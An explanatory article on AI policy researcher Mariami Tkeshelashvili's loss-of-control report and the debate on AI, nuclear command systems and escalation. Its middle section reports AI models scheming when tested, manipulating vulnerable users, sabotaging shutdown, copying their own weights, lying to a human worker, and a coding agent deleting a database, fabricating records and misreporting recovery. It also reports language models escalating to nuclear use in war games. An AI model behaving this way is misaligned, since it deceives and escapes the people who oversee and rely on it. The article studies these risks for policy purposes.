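# Mariami Tkeshelashvili and the debate on AI, escalation and misperception among nuclear-armed states

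## Tkeshelashvili's published work and the basics of nuclear deterrence

Mariami Tkeshelashvili is an AI policy researcher who studies the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. She is Director for Artificial Intelligence Security Policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and leads its AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which works with AI companies, researchers and policy specialists to identify risks from the most capable models. According to the IST profile *Mariami Tkeshelashvili*, she took a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), researched Russia, NATO and great-power competition in Germany and Czechia, and supported governments across Eurasia on issues including crisis management and electoral integrity. She interned at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) while at SAIS, according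 to CEPA. She was a Senior Associate at IST in December 2024 and its Deputy Director for AI security policy in February 2026, before becoming Director.

The debate about AI and nuclear escalation concerns what happens when nuclear-armed states adopt military AI. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists nine nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI. Just over half have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

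Tkeshelashvili does not appear to have made any public argument about nuclear weapons under her own name. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists "AI and NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) as a separate project from the one she leads. Her colleagues Alice Saltini, Sylvia Mishra and Philip Reiner wrote IST's July 2025 guide to NC3 systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, by Mishra and Reiner, surveys the AI tools that these systems use now or might use soon. IST also published *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) and *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), which is about a workshop held on April 10, 2025.

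### Second strike and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, the threat is credible only if enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. A counterforce attack targets the opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, to take that ability away.

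Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a rival could destroy 90 percent of them before launch, leaving twenty. If the rival's leaders regard twenty nuclear explosions as unacceptable, striking first gains them nothing. If they come to believe they could destroy 99 percent, leaving only two, some leaders might think the risk worth taking. Beliefs matter as much as actual capabilities, because a state can strike on a mistaken estimate, and its opponent can panic over a capability that does not exist.

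Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Large nuclear powers protect themselves by spreading weapons across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, an arrangement called the triad. A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it makes the decision to fire depend on whether the warning is true.

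### From detection to order

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack deter only if someone can still order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that makes such an order possible and is supposed to prevent an unauthorised one. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. By some estimates, the US system has more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

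In rough outline, US infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, ground radars track the object, and aircraft with their own radars fill gaps in coverage. Processing units search the incoming data for signs of a missile launch or a ballistic trajectory. Data above a preset threshold trigger an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This rule is based on dual phenomenology, the principle that a fault that produces a false reading from an infrared satellite is unlikely to produce the same false reading from a radar at the same moment.

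The alert then goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials check it against other sources. Decision-support software, which sorts information or suggests options to decision-makers, calculates where and when each incoming weapon will land. It also compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help analysts judge whether the alarm is genuine. Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Once he has decided, other software composes the order to the forces, an authenticated and encrypted message called the emergency action message.

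Delivering that order to a submarine is difficult because seawater blocks most radio waves. About ten fixed transmitters around the world broadcast at very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines, but the submarines can't reply this way. If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, Navy E-6B aircraft can receive the President's orders and relay them.

Designers of such a system face what Saltini and colleagues call the always-never dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Measures that serve one demand can make the other harder to meet. For example, a launch-on-warning posture helps an order take effect in time, while keeping warheads apart from their missiles guards against misuse but slows a launch. Warning systems can also fail in two ways. A false positive reports an attack that is not happening and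 could provoke a needless nuclear response, and a false negative misses a real attack.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, and secondarily in targeting. Because much of NC3 is classified, they infer this from official statements and other open sources, and almost all the detail they give is about the US. They describe the Russian system as vast and decades old, like the US one. They say the Chinese system is simpler and has no Cold War equipment to retrofit, which makes it easier for China to field new technology quickly.

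### Compliance failures and a crisis exercise

Tkeshelashvili's work on AI control began with failures in other industries. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) examined eleven cases from industries that they considered comparable to AI, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the CrowdStrike software outage. They sorted the causes into institutional failures, where executives do not build a culture of compliance; procedural failures, where training and internal procedures do not match the organisation's own policies; and performance failures, where an employee departs from a set process or an automated system does not work as intended. The cases also included Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a US nuclear power station, she said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024). In the same interview, she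 listed the risk that humans drop out of the decision-making loop among the main concerns about AI. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) covered strategies for reducing risk.

On April 8, 2025, Tkeshelashvili and her colleague Jennifer Tang ran a crisis exercise alongside a Johns Hopkins SAIS symposium in Washington. The exercise was separate from the nuclear workshop that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held two days later. Tkeshelashvili and Tang described the exercise the following month in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants played US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign actors including China, and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The scenario then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure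 and the possibility that China had discovered artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities.

The teams had to decide how to verify what they had heard and what response would be proportionate. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies. Tkeshelashvili and Tang concluded more cautiously that present crisis procedures "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. Their account has no nuclear element. It also does not record how the teams chose or where they disagreed, so it illustrates a kind of crisis but cannot show how governments would behave in one.

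### The loss-of-control report

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws on expert interviews, two tabletop exercises and discussions in Tkeshelashvili's working group between April and October 2025. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the unwanted results. Under this definition, a system that misbehaves while its operator can still stop it and repair the damage has not reached that state, however alarming its behaviour.

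They propose watching for the approach of such a state with indications and warning, a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts list in advance the signs they would expect to see before an attack, then track which ones appear. An *indicator* is a behaviour on that list that could signal movement towards loss of control. An *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. In the Cold War setting, "the opponent fuels its missiles" would be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of fuel trucks at a silo would be an indication.

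Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators and collect eleven groups of observations, mostly about large language models and the software agents built on them.

| Indicator | Meaning | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of an unintended goal behind an appearance of obedience | Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test |
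| Manipulation | Singling out and exploiting susceptible users or operators | With only two percent of users vulnerable, models learned to target them and behaved properly with the rest |
| Deception | Systematic creation of false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | A coding agent invented more than 4,000 user records after deleting a database |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
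| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond set limits | No case carries this label |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent trained with coins at the right-hand end of each level ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual weakening of alignment, the match between a system's conduct and its developers' intentions | Models trained for safety may lose that training's effect over repeated deployment |

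The empty cell matters because, according to the report's summary, all seven indicators are already occurring in experiments or in use. Two cases come close to filling the cell, but the report lists them under other headings. In one, some models copied what they treated as their own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, to an outside server. In the other, a pre-release test, GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and told him that it had a vision impairment. Writing alone in *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) made a narrower claim about the indicators, that "some of them" had appeared, which fits the evidence better.

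Much of that evidence comes from experiments that put a model under pressure to misbehave. They show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. In the shutdown tests, clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but did not end it for every model. The database case is stronger evidence because it happened in live use, in 2025. An AI coding agent deleted a company's working database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, filled it with invented records and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues infer that the agent hid its error to prevent people from intervening, but that motive is an interpretation, not an established fact about the incident.

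To turn such observations into a signal for policymakers, the report sets out a baseline and five warning levels:

- **Level 0, baseline:** no indications in research, testing or production, meaning systems in real use.
- **Level 1, low:** indications only in research or controlled evaluations.
- **Level 2, medium:** several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in production.
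- **Level 3, high:** repeated production incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together in one system.
- **Level 4, severe:** widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5, emergency:** control mechanisms have failed at a fundamental level, corrections do not work, and harm is spreading on a large scale.

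Ritika Verma, a cybersecurity specialist, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is that people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

The three researchers do not formally say which level the world had reached in February 2026, and their criteria do not settle it. They connect the database incident, which did measurable harm and involved concealment, and the GPT-4 test to three indicators: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. If meeting any one Level 4 criterion is enough, one contained accident puts the world at Level 4. If all the criteria must be met, the same accident fits Level 2, which expressly covers isolated incidents. A government would have to resolve this before attaching emergency measures to the levels.

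In the report's best-known argument, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues hold that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make decision-makers treat loss of control as a national, human and economic security priority. They do not estimate the actual probability, and they concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. As with insurance, the reasoning is that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify spending now. How much to spend depends on figures the report does not give, such as the size of the loss and how far a given measure would reduce its probability. The argument would justify monitoring, which is cheap, even at a probability well below five percent. It is a much weaker case for measures that sacrifice a lot, such as keeping useful systems out of service.

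In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 interview, Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight" that had already begun. A model might first withhold information, later actively mislead people, and then act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. She worries most about a decline so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late to act.

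She also asks readers to consider who is behind any claim about AI, which institution they represent and what incentives they have, and in her blog post she includes herself. The same questions apply to her report. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the project, and AI companies and safety research organisations took part in the closed meetings that informed it. Two of the twelve people thanked in the report, Buck Shlegeris and Fabien Roger, co-wrote a paper on AI control that the report cites. Much of the expert advice came from people who already work on the problem, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

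### Where nuclear weapons enter

The report touches on nuclear and military matters only briefly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention IST's NC3 work as an earlier project, cite nuclear power accidents among the precedents for operators losing control of complex systems, and list DEFCON, the US scale of military readiness, as one model for their warning levels. They call the monitoring of loss of control essential to "strategic stability", but they don't define the phrase or connect it to nuclear forces. They also quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that people could lose control if militaries and companies depend too heavily on automation.

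Any link from this framework to nuclear escalation is therefore an inference. In the most direct version, an AI agent inside a nuclear command system would exceed its limits and resist correction. Most of the nuclear debate does not depend on such a failure. A warning system could stay within its authorised limits, misread a radar track and lead a president to believe that an attack was under way. Its operators could switch it off at any time but would see no reason to, and under the report's definition it would still be under control.

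A closer connection is the report's distinction, taken from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, between *active* and *passive* loss of control. In active loss, the AI system undermines human control, while in passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though nothing prevents them from exercising it. An example of passive loss would be officers approving a machine's assessment because it has always been right before and they have only minutes to decide. Researchers on human judgement use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. None of the seven indicators would detect this bias, since they all describe the behaviour of the AI system and not that of the people who rely on it.

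## Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time to decide

The worry that AI will rush nuclear decisions is mostly about its use in conventional war. SIPRI's June 2025 paper focuses on military software that has no nuclear role, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. US early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A faster conventional battle can therefore put pressure on nuclear decisions even if no AI system is connected to a nuclear weapon.

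SIPRI reasons that AI speeds up detection, targeting and coordination, so each side has less time to work out what the other is doing. Commanders then rely on decision-support systems to keep up. These systems may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. Even a system that only describes can steer a leader towards escalation through what it displays and the wording it uses. The reasoning behind its output is often hidden, and a leader under time pressure has little chance to question it. SIPRI is concerned that humans will stay in the process but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

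There is good evidence that AI speeds up conventional operations. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI targeting system called Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with twenty people instead of more than 2,000. They add that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior US commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war cannot show how two nuclear-armed opponents would react to that speed.

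### Decisions that take minutes

Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have only minutes to make a nuclear decision in a launch-on-warning scenario but days or weeks in others. For instance, a government deciding whether to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war could deliberate for days. AI would affect that decision mainly through the intelligence its leaders read, and saving a few minutes in processing would hardly matter.

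Having only minutes to decide is mainly a problem for Russia and the United States, which SIPRI names as states that can launch within minutes of a warning. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and SIPRI says they typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch.

A leader who might launch on warning has the missile's flight time to decide, minus the time it takes to detect the launch, assess the alarm, and send and carry out an order. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. The upper figure is too long for launch on warning because it would take up the entire flight.

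The essay also argues that hypersonic glide weapons cut the time to decide to less than ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get closer to their targets before anyone detects them. This probably overstates the loss for a country with infrared satellites, which should detect the heat of the rocket that launches the weapon. It would take longer, though, to confirm the attack by radar and work out the target.

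The illustrative budget below assumes a 30-minute flight, with two minutes for detection and five for sending and carrying out the order, which leaves a window of 23 minutes. For the glide weapon, it uses nine minutes, the top of the essay's range. The assessment times, with and without AI, are also assumptions.

| | Window to verify and decide | Assessment | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
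| Ballistic missile | 23 min | 8 min | 15 min |
| Ballistic missile, AI-assisted assessment | 23 min | 3 min | 20 min |
| Glide weapon detected late | 9 min | 8 min | 1 min |
| Glide weapon detected late, AI-assisted assessment | 9 min | 3 min | 6 min |

Faster assessment gives a leader five more minutes to decide against either a ballistic missile or a glide weapon, and those minutes matter far more when the window is short. Yet even with AI's help, a leader facing a glide weapon has less than half the time of one facing a ballistic missile without it. AI can give leaders more time by speeding up analysis and less time by improving the attacker's weapons, so the net effect depends on which advances further.

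Saving staff time with AI doesn't necessarily give the leader longer to decide. If the staff finish their assessment five minutes early and the procedure then calls for a decision five minutes early, nobody has gained any time to think. General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Accelerating decisions is a different goal from allowing longer deliberation, and a command that wants longer deliberation has to reserve time for it. Reviewing additional information could also use up the time saved. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

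### How far to trust an alarm

The case for AI in early warning is that leaders would get better information sooner. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse data more fully. This could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that Northrop Grumman, a US defence company, was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that identifies missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. She adds that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or spot readings that point to a broken sensor.

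How much a more accurate system would help depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. As an illustration, suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given period before any alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

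In calm times, let *p*, the chance of an attack in a given period, be 1 in a million. Ten million periods would then produce about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a crisis, let *p* rise to 1 in 1,000. The same number of periods would produce 9,900 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 91 percent chance of being real. The system is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of the opponent's intentions, which radar cannot supply.

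If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, an alarm in calm times would still be false about 91 percent of the time. That would be an improvement, but not enough to justify acting on one alarm. It also would not correct a mistaken belief that an attack was likely. If flawed intelligence persuaded a leader that *p* was 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in a million, the leader would be almost certain that a false alarm was real.

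A second sensor helps much more. If two systems with the original error rates fail independently, both will raise a false alarm in only 1 of every 100 million periods. An alarm from both would have about a 99 percent chance of being real, even in calm times. This is the strength of the US two-sensor rule. Using one AI model to interpret both feeds could save time but remove this safeguard, because a single error in the model could produce two false alarms that appear to confirm each other.

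Nobody can measure these error rates well for a real nuclear crisis. Messmer points out that systems have little data from nuclear crises to train on, and that peacetime data are different. A model with an excellent peacetime record could misread the unusual force movements of a crisis.

### The Petrov case and automation bias

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. He thought the US was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. As Messmer recounts, the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, and Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

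Petrov's reasons match the two parts of the calculation. An attack with five missiles was improbable to begin with, and an untested system was likely to raise false alarms. Messmer credits Petrov with saving the world from nuclear escalation. That may be true, but escalation would also have required his superiors to believe the report and order a launch, and nobody can know whether they would have.

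Petrov's case disproves the claim that people under pressure always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence against a general tendency toward automation bias, because Petrov had an unusually good reason for doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose warning system had been right for twenty years would find it harder to distrust an alarm as Petrov did. Better AI could therefore reduce the number of false alarms but make each remaining one more dangerous.

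Conventional air defence offers examples of both too much and too little trust in machines. Messmer notes that the US Patriot missile system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were involved. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call this kind of error algorithm aversion, and a rule of simply distrusting machines would have made it more likely.

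Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

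In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training, but this made little difference to the public.

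This suggests that training can help people match their trust to a system's record, but the experiment cannot prove that training caused the difference, because the cadets were better at the task from the start and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. Neither group faced real consequences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also reports that evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts performed tasks from their actual work.

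Warning officers are experts in this sense, and they practise. A president, however, may face a real nuclear alarm only once, and would receive a conclusion that others had already drawn from the data.

### Human control of the launch decision

The AI Frontiers essay argues that leaders will never hand the launch decision to a machine, because politicians do not willingly give up the most important decision of their lives and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Opponents could also manipulate an AI system's inputs, and there has never been a nuclear war for it to learn from. US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control in 2024. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.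 A secret programme, however, would not appear among published requests.

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

One strategic reason to delegate anyway is that a threat may be more believable if the leader who makes it has given up some of the power to back down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments suggested that automated threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. Russia's Perimeter system, built to pass on a launch order if an attack destroys the leadership, suggests that governments are willing to consider automation.

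SIPRI's concern still applies if leaders never delegate the decision, because a president can keep the sole right to order a launch and still base the order on an AI-generated assessment. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that decision-makers may not even know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The AI Frontiers essay disputes the idea of a machine that launches on its own, but it accepts that AI raises the risk of war by shortening the time humans have to respond.

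In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. A promise of human control gives little detail about how such systems should work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. Based on the time budget and the false-alarm calculation, these might include a minimum period for deliberation and separate software for each type of sensor.

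### Language models in simulated crises

The most widely reported evidence on how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

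On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The player that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. On some turns, an accident rule replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

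At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The AI Frontiers essay reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but that figure is the share of games, not decisions. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2 choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

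The result most relevant to time pressure in Payne's simulation is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, which is a good reason to test models under varied conditions. But the deadline was a final turn after which a loss became permanent. It did not give the model less time to reason, so the finding is more about desperation than haste. Payne also notes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to.

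A game between models cannot show what a human leader would do with AI advice, because no human took part and the models acted as leaders rather than advisers. The models' instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and the rules rewarded escalation, so some of the aggression may reflect the design of the game. To learn how AI advice affects leaders, researchers would need to compare the choices experienced officials make in the same crisis with and without it.

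In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, published a test that puts models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked each version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

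Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers. Threats of nuclear use were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. These results differ greatly from those of Payne's games, but the two tests measure different things. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no territory at stake. They also had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models are more or less cautious than experts.

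The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

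The exact rates may not apply to the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since these tests. The instability would matter most in a launch-on-warning decision, because a leader with six minutes may see only one answer. An analyst with a week can ask a model the same question many times, notice that the answers conflict and discount them.

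## How AI could lead nuclear rivals to misjudge each other

A government can test its own AI models but not a rival's, and it may not even know that the rival's models exist.

### Why a rival's AI is hard to judge

States can count each other's missile silos from satellite photographs because silos are large and stay in one place, but the photographs show almost nothing about software. A command post looks the same from above whether its computers sort radar data or recommend targets, and an update can change the computers' function overnight.

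A state that stole a rival's AI software still could not tell how it would perform in a nuclear crisis, because nobody has used it in one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that engineers struggle to explain why the generative models they built give a particular answer. The state that owns a system may therefore misjudge it too, and a rival that stole its test results would learn only what the owner believes.

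Planners have to act despite this uncertainty, and they have reason to prepare for the worst when being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing needlessly. Suppose that preparing for a dangerous AI capability costs *C*, and that facing a real one unprepared would cause a loss of *L*. If preparation works, it is worth the cost whenever the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*. When *L* is fifty times *C*, that means any probability above 2 percent. A planner can therefore believe that a rival's AI is probably harmless and still put missiles on higher alert. The rival sees the alert but not the reasoning behind it, and now has its own reason to prepare.

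In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look like a threat to another. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that AI worsens this dilemma because rivals can hardly verify what a state's software is for. They may assume that it selects targets for a first strike or is already part of the nuclear command system.

### Overrating, underrating and misreading

A state can overestimate a rival's AI by believing the rival's boasts. In 2021 Russia's deputy defence minister, Ruslan Tsalikov, said his country already had the potential to lead the world in AI. A NATO planner who believed him might put forces on higher alert to match a capability that Russia did not have.

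A state that underrates a rival's system could attack when it would otherwise have held back. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders, secret for years. Perimeter was simple automation, not AI, but an American planner unaware of it could have believed that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation.

A state can also mistake a machine's action for a deliberate signal. Suppose an autonomous drone, sent to destroy air defences, attacks an early-warning radar because the radar resembles its assigned targets. The other side could conclude that someone was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike, even though no commander chose that radar. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning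 radar sites in 2024 and 2025, but do not suggest that software chose those targets. The attacks show that such weapons can reach equipment on which nuclear forces depend.

Nuclear rivals may have very little time to correct a mistake. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A missile without AI would have raised the same doubt about its warhead. Su and colleagues think Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster, which would give India another system to guess about.

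### Two meanings of deterrence

A state might know exactly what a rival's software does and still not know its purpose. Zatsepina argues that Russia and Western states mean different things by deterrence, and that AI could magnify the misunderstanding. She starts from the American theorist Kenneth Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons make states cautious because each can easily calculate what the other could do to it. This argument is less reassuring if the two sides calculate from different assumptions.

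In Western usage, a state deters by threatening to respond, and if it has to use force, deterrence has failed. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers active steps to restrain an opponent in peace and in war, including diplomacy, information campaigns, conventional strikes and possibly nuclear use. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy aims to keep opponents uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation, whereas Zatsepina says Western states prefer transparency. Russian military thinkers add the idea of reflexive control, shaping what opponents see and believe so that their own reasoning leads them to the choice Russia wants.

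Zatsepina cites research indicating that Russian planners are exploring decision-support systems that merge satellite images, sensor data and public reports, then suggest options to commanders. Under the Western idea of deterrence, such a system helps leaders check whether an attack is real before they respond, which should reassure a rival. Under the Russian idea, it could also help them choose an early restraining step or work out which signals would influence an opponent. A Western government that saw only the software could not tell which use Moscow intended.

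The misreading could also happen inside the software. Suppose Russia moves conventional missiles forward to deter NATO, and a NATO system trained on Western assumptions labels the move as preparation for an attack. NATO raises its alert level, and a Russian system labels that as preparation for a first strike. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an unintended effect on the other side. Zatsepina distinguishes it from accidental escalation, which results from unplanned events such as a malfunction. More reliable software would not prevent the escalation in this example, because both systems worked as designed.

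Tkeshelashvili's evidence consists of Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and other scholars' work, and she says she makes no empirical claims about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Her sources can show that Russian officials describe deterrence differently, but not that Russian software reflects the difference or that AI makes misreading more likely.

In Tkeshelashvili's clearest example of misreading, which does not involve AI, Western analysts have repeatedly assumed that Russia exploits a gap in low-yield nuclear weapons to leave Washington with a dilemma over how to respond. Two specialists she cites found no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine.

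People already make this mistake, and AI could either repeat it or help correct it. Zatsepina acknowledges proposals to use AI to understand an opponent's motives, but argues that all such stabilising uses depend on conditions such as transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. That seems too strong in this case, because NATO could train its own software on Russian doctrine without Moscow's cooperation. A deliberately uncertain doctrine is a harder problem, because it gives the software little to predict from.

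### Doubts about the effect on deterrence

Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, doubts that military AI has any single effect on deterrence. She compares AI to electricity, which works through other things, so an intelligence tool, a drone and a cyber weapon that use it each raise different problems. AI could even prevent misjudgements by giving states better information about a rival's capabilities and intentions, if the software is reliable and its data are not badly biased.

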